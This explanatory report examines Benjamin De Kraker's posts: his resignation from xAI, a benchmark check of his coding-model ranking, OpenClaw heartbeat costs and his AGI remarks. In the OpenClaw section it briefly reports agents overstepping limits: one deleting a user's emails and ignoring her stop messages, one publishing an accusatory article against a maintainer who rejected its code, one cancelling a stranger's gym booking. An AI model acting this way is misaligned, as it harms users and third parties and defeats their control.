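# Benjamin De Kraker's posts on AI models, AI labs and progress towards AGI

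## Who is Benjamin De Kraker, and how much of his commentary can be checked?

Benjamin De Kraker is an AI developer who writes about AI on X, Elon Musk's social network. Until February 2025 he worked at xAI, the Musk-founded company that makes the Grok language models. He has ranked models, reported what an AI tool costs to run, and reacted to news about AI companies. The press noticed him mainly because of one post, a list of the best models for writing code, which he says led to his departure from xAI.

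De Kraker's commentary can be checked only in part, because few of his posts are easy to find in their original wording. Posts like these are published without an editor and usually without data, so their worth depends on whether readers can later compare the exact words with what happened.

### Terms

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. People compare models by using them and forming an opinion, or by running a benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks. De Kraker presented his coding list as opinion.

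De Kraker's 2026 posts mention OpenClaw, an AI agent. In an AI agent, a language model uses software tools to take actions over many steps. *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026) describes OpenClaw as an agent that people install and run on their own machines. Peter Steinberger built it alone, and it was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. Agents like this usually access their model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Model companies charge for API use by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word.

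In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions vary. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, Bergmann and Downie (2024) require AI to match or exceed people across any task, and add that academics do not agree on what would qualify. Whether a forecast came true could depend on the choice between "most" and "any", so a dated prediction of AGI means little unless its author says which they mean. De Kraker's surviving posts contain no dated prediction of AGI.

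### His work at xAI and since

Little public information is available about his career before xAI. In *Elon Musk’s AI Company Just Sacked an Engineer for Posting About Its*, Futurism writer Al-Sibai calls him a "longtime AI dev" but names no earlier employer or project.

His role at xAI is clearer. Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to* (2025) places him on the Human Data team. At AI companies, teams with that name generally organise the examples, ratings and corrections that people produce for training and testing models. De Kraker wrote that he spent most of his time there on one feature of Grok, which he would not name because he considered that "actual" confidential information.

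Several headlines call him an engineer. He described himself as a low-level employee and, in a reply to another user, as "very low level." His rank affects how far readers can rely on his inside knowledge. Someone in that position sees how a product team works and what instructions management gives it, but does not necessarily see the results of training runs or know what executives are planning.

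When he left, he wrote that he would get another job or build one. It is unclear which he did. Press reports from 2026 don't name an employer. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Dipping Into the Rejected Candidates Pile After Admitting xAI* calls him a developer, and Notebookcheck calls him a tech enthusiast.

### The resignation

On 8 February 2025, De Kraker posted a ranking of AI models for coding. He labelled it as his opinion and put three OpenAI models ahead of xAI's then-unreleased Grok 3, which he marked "expected, tbd". According to De Kraker, xAI then told him to delete the post or be fired, saying that even the words "Grok 3 - TBD" were confidential.

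De Kraker considered deleting it but decided against it because, he explained, a person who starts giving up mild opinions is on a slippery slope. On 12 February he announced his resignation in a long post on X, which TechIssuesToday reprinted in full. Musk replied, "That's weird," and De Kraker agreed.

Windows Central took Musk's two-word reply as a comment on the forced resignation, which is the natural reading, but the reply does not show whether he objected to the demand, the resignation or the whole affair. Al-Sibai found no further development in the case and guessed that either Musk had not tried to get De Kraker his job back or De Kraker had refused.

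None of this coverage includes an explanation from xAI. TechIssuesToday, which published before Musk replied, noted that neither he nor the company had made a statement. Later reports add only his two-word reply. De Kraker is therefore the only source for the threat of dismissal and the reason for it. His account is somewhat more credible because he made the accusation at once, under his own name, on a network owned by the head of the company, and because Musk replied without disputing it. But companies often stay silent about personnel matters, so xAI's silence doesn't confirm his account.

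At least one user on X thought the post might be a breach of confidentiality. De Kraker answered that xAI had already acknowledged Grok 3 in its blog and that Musk had mentioned it many times. The evidence supports him on that narrow point. Al-Sibai notes that Musk had announced the model on X more than a month earlier, and TechIssuesToday reproduced several of Musk's posts about it.

An employer might also have worried that when an employee ranks an unreleased model below its rivals, readers may suspect he has seen internal test results, however he labels the list. De Kraker denied having any such knowledge and wrote that Grok 3 might turn out to be at the top. He also denied that he had disparaged the model, telling critics it would be "very good" if it coded better than Claude 3.5, a model from the rival company Anthropic.

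De Kraker suspected that the low placing had annoyed someone at xAI, writing "Maybe. Probably." Al-Sibai suggests that the threat came because he had been honest about Grok 3's current capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with De Kraker's own statement that he did not know how the model would compare. Another user proposed that xAI had invented the confidentiality complaint because it wanted him to call Grok 3 the best model ever, or even AGI. De Kraker called this "possible and also ridiculous."

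He also conceded that xAI had the right to make the demand, but he objected that it was absurd and that it came from a company whose leaders claimed to champion free speech. Short retellings tend to omit this concession and present the affair as a dispute over whether he was allowed to post at all.

Some reports contain errors. The headline on Al-Sibai's article says xAI fired De Kraker, but he resigned under threat of dismissal. Muchai's *Delete or get fired* dates the resignation post to 12 January, which is impossible because the ranking that set off the dispute appeared on 8 February. Windows Central embedded both posts with their dates, so its chronology is the safest to follow.

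De Kraker has worked inside one AI company, xAI, which most commentators on X have not, and he left it in a public quarrel. His later remarks about xAI may draw on things he saw, but they may also reflect a grievance. His resignation post included the hope that "Elon and xAI win", and he told other users that he was proud of his team's work. By March 2026 he was describing the company much more harshly.

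De Kraker's inside knowledge of xAI is also out of date, because it comes from before February 2025 and the company has changed since. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026), xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and Musk wrote the next month that he was rebuilding xAI "from the foundations up". Gizmodo counted only two of Musk's twelve original co-founders still there. De Kraker's time at xAI gives him no comparable inside view of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so his opinions of their models are those of an experienced user.

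### What survives of his posts

The easily accessible record falls into two clusters, one from February 2025 and one from early 2026.

| Date | What he posted | How it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2025 | Ranking of models for coding | Dated embed in Windows Central; screenshot in TechIssuesToday |
| 12 February 2025 | Resignation | Full text in TechIssuesToday |
| February 2025 | Replies to critics | Short quotations in TechIssuesToday |
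| January to March 2026 | Eight reactions to news | The texxr archive |
| Early 2026 | Cost of running OpenClaw | Press reports, including Notebookcheck |
| March 2026 | Account of working at xAI | Paraphrase and short quotations in Gizmodo |

The ranking is among the best preserved of these, probably because of the demand to delete it. Few journalists would have had a reason to reproduce a list of coding models if De Kraker hadn't resigned, and TechIssuesToday took its screenshot in case the post disappeared.

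The posts that survive only in paraphrase are weaker evidence. Gizmodo reports, for example, that xAI told De Kraker to delete another post, in which he had asked people for ideas to improve Grok, and that X suspended his account. The article does not give the date or length of the suspension. His full wording might include both, and might show whether he blamed the suspension on the post or only mentioned the two together.

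The largest single source for 2026 is texxr, a website that collects social media posts and attaches them to news headlines. Its page for De Kraker gives a total of 75 posts, but an accessible copy shows eight distinct ones, all from January to March 2026. The site repeats one post under several headlines, which may explain part of the difference. If the total counts every appearance, there are fewer than 75 separate posts, perhaps far fewer.

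Posts enter the texxr archive through news stories, so it mostly holds the sentence or two of approval, doubt or mockery that De Kraker wrote when a story broke. A long argument about where AI agents are heading, written on a day without a matching headline, has no obvious way in, and neither does a discussion he carried on in replies over several days. Someone who knew him only from texxr would probably conclude that he writes only short remarks, but the archive would look much the same if he also wrote at length.

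His post about the cost of OpenClaw is missing from the texxr copy, although Notebookcheck cites him for the estimate that conversations and complex tasks can easily add $20 a day to the bill. The post gave a practical cost figure, which made it more useful to readers than most reactions to headlines.

Journalists were also selective, covering De Kraker when he quarrelled with a famous employer and when he supplied a striking figure. An accurate but dull prediction would not have interested them or texxr.

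The archive and the press coverage contain none of his posts from 2023 or 2024, from the rest of 2025 after the resignation, or since March 2026. He may have written a great deal in those periods. A post predicting a date for AGI could easily be among the missing ones, so not finding one is weak evidence that he never made such a prediction.

### Judgements, forecasts and jokes

The surviving posts need different kinds of checking. In many of them, De Kraker judges a current product, for example by saying that one model writes better code than another. Other people can test such a judgement while both models are available, and can compare it with benchmark results from the same month. Later events cannot refute it, because even if the lower-ranked model overtakes its rival six months later, his judgement may still have been correct when he made it.

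Later events can show a forecast to be right or wrong if it names an observable outcome, and preferably a date. De Kraker's ranking mixes forecasts with judgements. Most entries are judgements of models that people could already use, but the entry for Grok 3 is a forecast because the model was not yet out. The "tbd" beside it indicates how little confidence he placed in it. He also wrote that Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro series would "probably move up", which is a forecast with no deadline.

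Some of De Kraker's apparent forecasts are too vague to score. In his resignation post, he predicted that Grok 3 would probably be good at some things and imperfect at others, which is true of every model released so far.

Jokes are the hardest posts to sort, particularly in an archive of quick reactions. Someone who responds to a headline by writing that programmers have a week left may be predicting mass unemployment or making fun of the headline, and a copied post often lacks the replies that would show which. Scoring jokes as forecasts would unfairly count against De Kraker when they turned out false and give him undeserved credit when they happened to come true. It is safer to leave a post out of the score when its wording leaves real doubt about whether he was joking.

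## How did he rank coding models in February 2025, and was he right?

De Kraker's ranking of 8 February 2025, which xAI told him to delete, covered nine models. The copy in Windows Central has them in this order:

| Place | Model | His remark | What it was at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | o1-pro | "all kind of tied" | A version of OpenAI's o1 that computes for longer, on a $200-a-month plan |
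| 1–3 | o1 | as above | OpenAI's main reasoning model |
| 1–3 | o3-mini | as above | OpenAI's newer, smaller and cheaper reasoning model |
| 4 | Grok 3 | "expected, tbd" | xAI's next model, not yet out |
| 5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none | Anthropic's leading general-purpose model |
| 6 | DeepSeek | none | A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek |
| 7 | GPT-4o | none | OpenAI's general-purpose model, without extended reasoning |
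| 8 | Grok 2 | none | xAI's existing model |
| 9 | Gemini 2.0 Pro series | "might be higher, will probably move up" | Google's newest large model, in an experimental version |

The list was reasonable for its date. It matches one independent benchmark on 17 of 27 pairs of models and another on 12 of 14. Most of the mismatches with the first benchmark involve Grok 3 and Gemini, the two entries he had marked as uncertain.

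He did not say what he meant by "for code", which might mean solving short puzzles, editing files in an existing project or finding a bug in a large one. Models that do well at one of these can do worse at another. He named no test and did not mention price. He also wrote only "DeepSeek", although the company offered two well-known models, a general-purpose model called V3 and a reasoning model called R1, which came out on 20 January 2025 and was much better at code.

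Apart from its forecasts for Grok 3 and Gemini, the list describes only how models compared in February 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, sixteen days after he wrote the list. The model immediately topped a coding leaderboard, but that does not show that the list was wrong when he wrote it.

### Counting the pairs

One way to check De Kraker's ranking against a benchmark is to count the pairs of models in which the one he placed higher also scored higher. Nine models make 36 pairs, but he called three models tied, which removes the three pairs among them and leaves 33. A random order would agree with the benchmark on about half of those.

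LiveBench is an independent benchmark with recent questions and objective scoring. Unbiased AI Bench's *Coding* reproduces LiveBench's coding scores for every model on the list except o1-pro, which leaves 27 pairs to compare. Most of the scores date from February or March 2025.

The second benchmark, Aider Polyglot, is closer to everyday programming. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, it consists of 225 difficult exercises in six programming languages. The model has to edit files, and if its code fails the tests, it sees the results and tries once more. The scores for o1 and o3-mini come from Willison's *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (2025), and those for Grok 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and R1 come from AI Stats' *Aider Polyglot*. Three of the models De Kraker ranked, o1-pro, Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Pro, have no usable score on this benchmark.

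In this table, DeepSeek means R1. The "pairs" columns compare each model with those he placed below it.

| Model, in his order | LiveBench coding | Pairs that agree | Aider Polyglot | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-pro | no score | – | no score | – |
| o1 | 59.9% | 3 of 6 | 61.7% | 4 of 4 |
| o3-mini | 70.3% | 6 of 6 | 60.4% | 4 of 4 |
| Grok 3 | 52.7% | 1 of 5 | 53.3% | 2 of 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 3 of 4 | 51.6% | 1 of 2 |
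| DeepSeek R1 | 67.4% | 3 of 3 | 56.9% | 1 of 1 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5% | 1 of 2 | 30.7% or 45.3% | – |
| Grok 2 | 41.7% | 0 of 1 | no score | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 63.5% | – | no score | – |
| **Total** | | **17 of 27** | | **12 of 14** |

For GPT-4o, AI Stats lists 30.7% for the August 2024 version, and *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, gives 45.3%. GPT-4o is last of the six with either figure, so the count stays the same.

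Seven of the ten disagreements on LiveBench involve Grok 3 or Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without those two models, De Kraker's order matches 11 of 14 pairs. In the other three disagreements, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and R1 both beat o1, and R1 beat Claude.

If De Kraker meant V3, this copy of LiveBench can't be used to check where he ranked it. The only other DeepSeek score there, 46.2% for a model listed as DeepSeek Chat, is dated 11 December 2024, about two weeks before V3 came out.

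The total of 17 could easily have been 16 or 19, because some of these results rest on very small gaps and the copy of the data isn't perfect. Grok 3 trails GPT-4o by 0.8 points on LiveBench, and the GPT-4o score is dated 27 March, so it may belong to a later version than the one De Kraker used. The data also gives Claude Haiku 3.5 and the much later Claude Haiku 4.5 the same score and February 2025 date, which looks like a matching error.

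The choice of benchmark matters more. For the six models with scores on both, his ranking agrees with Aider on 12 of 14 pairs and with LiveBench on only 8, so the missing models cannot explain the whole difference. Much of it comes from o1, which did far better on Aider's file-editing exercises than on LiveBench's questions.

A third benchmark, SWE-bench, barely separates his leading models. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) describes it as a test of whether a model can resolve real problem reports from twelve Python projects. In *LLMs4All*'s table, o1, o3-mini, R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all score between 48.9% and 49.3%. By this measure, "all kind of tied" describes more of the models on his list than he applied it to.

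De Kraker's tie for first place between o1 and o3-mini holds up well on Aider, where they were 1.3 points apart, or about three exercises. But on LiveBench they were more than ten points apart. They also differed in price: by Willison's figures, the full Aider test cost $186.50 with o1 and $18.16 with o3-mini, a tenfold difference that would have mattered to a programmer choosing between them.

If De Kraker meant R1, ranking it below Claude 3.5 Sonnet was his weakest judgement of a released model. R1 beat Claude on both LiveBench and Aider. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, DeepSeek's own tests had R1 ahead of Claude on 19 of 21 benchmarks, and ahead of o1 by 65.9% to 63.4% on LiveCodeBench, a frequently updated set of coding problems. DeepSeek was testing its own product, so those results deserve some suspicion, but an outside researcher's results also favour the company. On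 Carlini's *evaluation examples*, a personal collection of tasks that includes a lot of programming, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 71% and o3-mini 70%. R1 probably belonged in or near De Kraker's top group.

### The forecast for Grok 3

De Kraker expected Grok 3 to rank just below OpenAI's reasoning models and just above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. xAI's launch results, published eleven days later, suggested that he had placed it too low.

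xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports two kinds of score, because users could turn the model's reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, Grok 3 solved 57.0% of LiveCodeBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.2%, Gemini 2.0 36.0%, DeepSeek V3 33.1% and GPT-4o 32.3%. All four were models that he had put below Grok 3, so these figures support him. With reasoning on, Grok 3 reached 79.4%. DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that the reasoning version also outperformed o3-mini, which he had put above it.

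The method behind the comparison with o3-mini was disputed. xAI's best result for Grok 3 on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, was 93.3%. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) explains that this score used "consensus at 64" (cons@64), in which the model answers each problem 64 times and its most frequent answer counts. Without that method, Grok 3 scored 77.3%. Comparing a 64-sample score with a rival's single-sample score favours the model that had 64 tries, because voting removes many of its occasional mistakes.

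xAI labelled the mathematics score as cons@64 and then gave the 79.4% for coding without stating how many samples lay behind it. The claim that Grok 3 beat o3-mini at code is therefore weaker than the claim that it beat Claude and GPT-4o with reasoning off.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left the company, tried Grok 3 for about two hours at launch. In *The AI Arms Race*, Seitz (2025) quotes his conclusion that, with reasoning on, it felt close to OpenAI's strongest models, such as o1-pro, and slightly better than DeepSeek-R1. De Kraker had ranked it almost exactly the same way. Karpathy called his trial a quick "vibe check", warned that models can answer differently each time and wanted to see more evaluations. He was also judging the whole model, not only the code it wrote.

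Grok 3 did less well in later independent tests. On Aider it scored 53.3%, behind o1, o3-mini and R1. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, De Kraker's own standard for a "very good" model, by only 1.7 points, or about four of the 225 exercises. On LiveBench it scored more than eleven points below Claude.

*IFEvalCode* (2025), which tests whether models write code that follows detailed instructions, puts Grok 3 further behind. Grok 3 averaged 20.0% and 18.5% on the test's two measures, against 33.1% and 22.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32.2% and 22.0% for GPT-4o. On the first measure, it scored 46.0% in JavaScript, slightly better than Claude, but 4.0% in the closely related language TypeScript and zero in C#. Gaps like that may come partly from how Grok 3 formatted its answers, so the test probably understates how well it could program.

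Fourth place was a good guess for Grok 3 based on Aider and Karpathy, but too low based on xAI and too high based on LiveBench and *IFEvalCode*. These assessments may differ partly because "Grok 3" covered two modes, and not every leaderboard lists which one was tested. De Kraker's "tbd" was sensible, since people still disagreed about the model's rank after its release.

### The forecast for Gemini

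De Kraker's clearest mistake on the list was putting Gemini 2.0 Pro last, though he correctly noted that it "might be higher". The model scored 63.5% on LiveBench in a result dated 6 February, two days before his post. That was half a point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and well ahead of o1, GPT-4o and Grok 2.

It is harder to tell whether the model then moved up. In xAI's launch table later in February, Gemini 2.0 scored above DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, again placing higher than De Kraker had ranked it. But both results suggest that he had underrated the model from the start, and neither shows that it improved. Google soon replaced it, so it had little time to move up.

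The replacement, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked much higher. Its first preview, released on 25 March 2025, took first place on LiveBench with 85.9%, more than fifteen points above o3-mini. Steel.dev's *Aider*, a copy of the official Aider leaderboard, lists three successive versions at 72.9%, 76.9% and 83.1%. The last, from June, beat xAI's next major model, Grok 4, which scored 79.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5 later took the lead with 88.0%.

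De Kraker wrote "Gemini 2.0 Pro Series", which, read strictly, does not include 2.5 Pro. There is little evidence that he was right about the 2.0 models, but if he meant that Google would rise in coding, he was right within seven weeks. He gave no date and no rank for Gemini to reach, so he deserves credit for predicting the direction but little else.

### Where the labs stand in late 2026

Grok's position in coding worsened before it improved. In March 2026 Musk told a conference that "Grok is currently behind in coding", according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*. xAI employees told the Financial Times that Grok trailed Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. To catch up, xAI hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from the coding company Cursor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’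 as only 2 co-founders remain* (2026). In their review of coding assistants, Kan and colleagues listed eleven families of models among that spring's notable releases, and Grok was not one of them.

By August the gap had narrowed. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) ranked Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index, behind only Anthropic's models. xAI had by then become SpaceXAI. Grok 4.6 also scored 88.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that use a computer's command line, in line with the leading models.

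The models' scores spread out again on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder version of the same test. *Grok 4.6 Scores 26% and 88% on the Same Benchmark Line* (Owen, 2026) lists the scores from xAI's own documentation: 43.5% for Claude Opus 5, 34.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.0% for Grok 4.6. xAI ran Grok at a lower effort setting than the other two models, so the true gap may be smaller.

The most useful independent comparison that includes Grok comes from the community behind Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave twelve models 21 programming tasks, with three attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 completed 92% of its runs. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, each completed 90%, GPT-5.6 Sol 84% and Grok 4.6 83%. Kryukov and Petrov estimated random variation at about five points either way, so Grok and GPT-5.6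 Sol were effectively level, while Opus 5 had a real lead over both. Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, completed 71%. All the tasks used a single application, so the order might change with other kinds of software.

Newer models have come out since. In September, Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which uses private code from real companies, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first, with 38.8% of tasks resolved, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. Google did better on a broader index in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. On 6 October, Gemini 4 Argon led that index with 68.9%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.1%, while Grok 4.7 came sixth with 55.0%. The index mixes software with finance and other work, so it is weaker evidence about coding than the Rails and Real-SWE results.

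## What has he said about AI agents and the pace of progress towards AGI?

In January 2026, De Kraker described Clawdbot, the AI agent now called OpenClaw, as useful but "not doing anything miraculous", because it connects existing APIs. The APIs did already exist, but combining them might still do something new. His warning about the cost of running the agent has held up better. He has no known forecast for AGI.

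He was writing at the height of the excitement about OpenClaw. Willison (2026) traced the project back to 24 November 2025, when it was called Warelay and only relayed WhatsApp messages. By mid-February it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like. Some users called it "AI with hands", according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*.

### How the agent works

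OpenClaw combines a language model with stored memory, software tools and a timer. A program called the gateway runs on the user's computer and connects these parts. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the memory consists of text files that both the user and the agent can edit. One file describes the user, and others cover the agent's identity, rules and tools.

When a user asks the agent to move a meeting, for example, the gateway passes the message to the model with the memory files, the earlier conversation and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to use a tool, perhaps to read the calendar. The gateway runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The model retains nothing between calls, so the gateway has to resend the context each time.

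The timer, called the heartbeat, starts the same cycle every 30 minutes by default, without a message from the user. The gateway prompts the model to check whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, the model returns a fixed code phrase, which the gateway normally discards, according to OpenClaw's documentation. The user sees nothing but still pays for the check.

### Can familiar parts do something new?

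De Kraker describes the parts accurately. *Who is OpenClaw for?*, a blog post by someone who tried the agent and found it underwhelming, describes them in much the same way. It calls the heartbeat a "cron job", the usual term for a task that a computer runs on a schedule. Programmers have used cron jobs for decades.

But a system's abilities also depend on how its parts work together. A chatbot can draft an email to a car dealer, and a timer can trigger a check of the inbox, but neither can negotiate alone. Reece (2026) quotes Willison's example of a Clawdbot that bought its owner a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. Reece thought the heartbeat "really is something new".

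Long before 2026, a programmer could have written a script that connected an inbox to a timer, but it would have needed a rule for every kind of reply. A language model can respond to an offer that nobody anticipated. The novelty is in letting such a model act when nobody has just asked it to.

Other developers soon treated this combination as its own category. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy called such programs "Claws" and described them as a new layer on top of AI agents. Willison considered scheduling one of their two main attractions, and on 25 February he reported that Anthropic had added scheduled tasks to its agent, Cowork. This is better evidence that people wanted the feature than that it was novel, since companies also copy features that are merely convenient.

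De Kraker's view has some support too, because much of OpenClaw's ability came from the model. *OpenClaw and Moltbook* describes a user who switched to GPT-4o-mini to save money. That model failed five times to fix simple programming errors, which the larger GPT-4o then fixed on its first attempt using the same agent software.

The combination also failed in ways that its parts could not have failed separately. Summer Yue told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation to make room, which removed her instruction. The agent began deleting emails and continued despite messages she sent from her phone telling it to stop. This failure required both a chatbot that could lose an instruction and tools that could delete emails.

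In another case Willison describes, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an agent that was apparently running on OpenClaw. The agent then published an article accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh said he knew of no earlier real-world incident like it. Some readers doubted that the agent had acted on its own, and Willison noted that its owner could easily have prompted it to write the article.

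De Kraker's remark that OpenClaw was "not doing anything miraculous" was a fair answer to the more excited testimonials. He did not claim that it could do nothing new, and that claim would have been wrong.

### The heartbeat bill

It is harder to establish what De Kraker reported about costs, because his original post is missing from the accessible record and later accounts differ. Notebookcheck describes a user whose agent made about 25 heartbeat checks overnight and spent $18.75. Each check effectively asked Claude Opus, an expensive Anthropic model, whether it was daytime yet. The article does not name this user and mentions De Kraker only afterwards, crediting him with the estimate that other work could add $20 a day.

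According to Clawdocs' *Cost Management*, an OpenClaw guide, the overnight bill was De Kraker's own and used up his balance of about $20. This is probably correct, since $20 pays for 26 checks at $0.75 each, close to the reported "about 25". Notebookcheck may have mistaken his $20 balance for a separate daily cost, but only the original post could confirm that.

The question about daytime probably came from the agent's checklist. The hosting company TransIP published an example checklist that includes an instruction to do a "lightweight check-in" if it is daytime. To follow that instruction, the model first has to work out whether it is daytime.

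Almost all the cost came from the text sent with the question. Each check sent about 120,000 tokens. *OpenClaw and Moltbook* estimates that the conversation history accounts for 50,000 to 120,000 tokens of a typical check, and the instructions and tool descriptions for another 10,000 to 25,000. The model's reasoning and reply add 2,000 at most.

Clawdocs gives the price of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's top model at the time, as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The bill then works out as follows:

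| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input for one check, at the normal price | 120,000 × $5 per million | $0.60 |
| One check, as reported | – | $0.75 |
| The night | 25 × $0.75 | $18.75 |
| A full day, one check every 30 minutes | 48 × $0.75 | $36 |
| A 30-day month | 30 × $36 | $1,080 |

The reported cost is 15 cents more than the normal input price. The model's reply cannot explain the difference, because 2,000 output tokens cost only 5 cents. Caching is a more likely explanation. Anthropic charges 25% extra to store a prompt for five minutes, and repeating the prompt within that time costs a tenth of the normal price. OpenClaw uses this cache automatically. The checks were 30 minutes apart, so the stored copy had always expired, and the user paid the surcharge every time without getting the discount. Adding 25% to $0.60 gives $0.75, the reported cost.

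If that explanation is right, checking more often would have been cheaper. A check every four minutes would have kept the stored copy from expiring and cost about 6 cents each time, or roughly $22 a day instead of $36.

*OpenClaw and Moltbook* also gives the cost as $36 a day but uses prices of $15 and $75 per million tokens. Those prices do not match the reported bill, because the input alone would cost $1.80 a check.

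The $36 figure is realistic for a badly configured agent but not for a typical one. It assumes that the context stays at 120,000 tokens all day, but OpenClaw starts a fresh session at 4 a.m. by default. Clawdocs reports that 90% of users spend less than $12 a day. But Notebookcheck reports that the German magazine *c't* spent more than $100 in one day of testing.

### What happened to OpenClaw

Users can cut the cost of the heartbeat. Running it only between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. saves 42%, and checking hourly saves half. Using a cheaper model saves far more. According to Clawdocs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite can do the same checks for about $14 a month, compared with $1,080 for Opus.

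According to Clawdocs' *Day 3*, the heartbeat now runs hourly by default for people who log in with an Anthropic account or token, but still every 30 minutes for everyone else. That includes people who use an ordinary API key and pay for each check.

Slowing the heartbeat does not always save much money. In *Reducing OpenClaw token usage*, a user who had tried it found that the bill barely fell. According to the logs, every scheduled job and group-chat reply was resending its own growing transcript. Daily use fell from about 2.2 million tokens to 256,000, mainly because the user shortened those transcripts, reset old sessions and removed duplicated work. Resent context was the main problem, and it had also made De Kraker's checks expensive, but in this case most of it did not come from the heartbeat.

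Until April 2026, many users could avoid these charges by connecting OpenClaw to a Claude subscription, which started at $20 a month. On 3 April, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would no longer cover outside agents. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that users would have to pay through the API or a new pay-as-you-go option. Anthropic's Boris Cherny said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools."

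De Kraker's warning had mainly concerned people paying by the token, but now it applied to anyone who ran OpenClaw on Claude. In *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst at the research firm Forrester describes facing costs of $25 to $50 a day after the change. He moved his assistant to the Chinese model Kimi 2.5, which was about 20 times cheaper, and kept Claude for serious programming. His everyday tasks didn't need a top model, unlike the programming job that GPT-4o-mini had failed at. Other users run a model on their own computers, which Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* recommends to anyone who wants no API bill.

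People kept using OpenClaw despite the cost and its creator's move to OpenAI. The security specialist Troy Hunt used one bot to help process data breaches, and a colleague used another to check their website for inconsistencies. Hunt spent $854 on Claude tokens in a couple of weeks, which he thought reasonable compared with paying an employee. De Kraker's $20 seems worse value because it paid only for repeated checks confirming that it was night.

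In August 2026, an OpenClaw agent trying to get its user into a full gym class found that the booking system let it cancel other people's reservations. It tested this on the person at the top of the waiting list, and the cancellation went through. Every part, including the booking system's API, was ordinary, and nobody seems to have told the agent to look for a security flaw.

De Kraker's judgement that OpenClaw was useful still holds, as does his warning that it could waste money unnoticed. The figure of $0.75 a check is out of date because it depended on one model, one price and a very long context.

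### His views on AGI

De Kraker's accessible posts give no date, definition or probability for AGI, and his opinion of OpenClaw does not imply a timeline. Someone can consider a popular agent a neat arrangement of existing APIs and still expect AGI soon, because AGI's timing depends mostly on how quickly the underlying models improve.

In another 2026 post, he joked about "Claude 5" advising Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The joke doesn't show what he thought Anthropic's models could do.

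The writer Benjamin Todd (not De Kraker) argued in *The Case for AGI by 2030* that there was a surprisingly good case for AGI by that date, though it was not guaranteed.

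## How has he compared the labs, and what happened next?

In January 2026, De Kraker suggested that advertising might make ChatGPT lose more market share than anything had yet. ChatGPT's share did fall over the next four months, but it had already been falling for a year, and no public data show that ads caused the drop. This is the only one of his remarks about AI companies in early 2026 that can be tested against figures. His February remarks about OpenAI's communication and xAI's staff are opinions.

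### Did advertising cost ChatGPT market share?

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. The ads would appear below answers for free users and for subscribers to Go, an $8-a-month plan (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, so people who disliked ads had an alternative.

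De Kraker's prediction had no deadline, and "market share" could mean users, visits or revenue. It would also be hard to fulfil, because ChatGPT had already lost a lot of market share to its rivals.

OpenAI's test of ads in ChatGPT began on 9 February, according to Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026). At first only logged-in adults in the United States on the free and cheapest plans saw ads. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI labelled the ads, separated them from the answers and kept them out of chats about health, mental health or politics. OpenAI chose ads using people's conversations and location, but did not share the conversations with advertisers.

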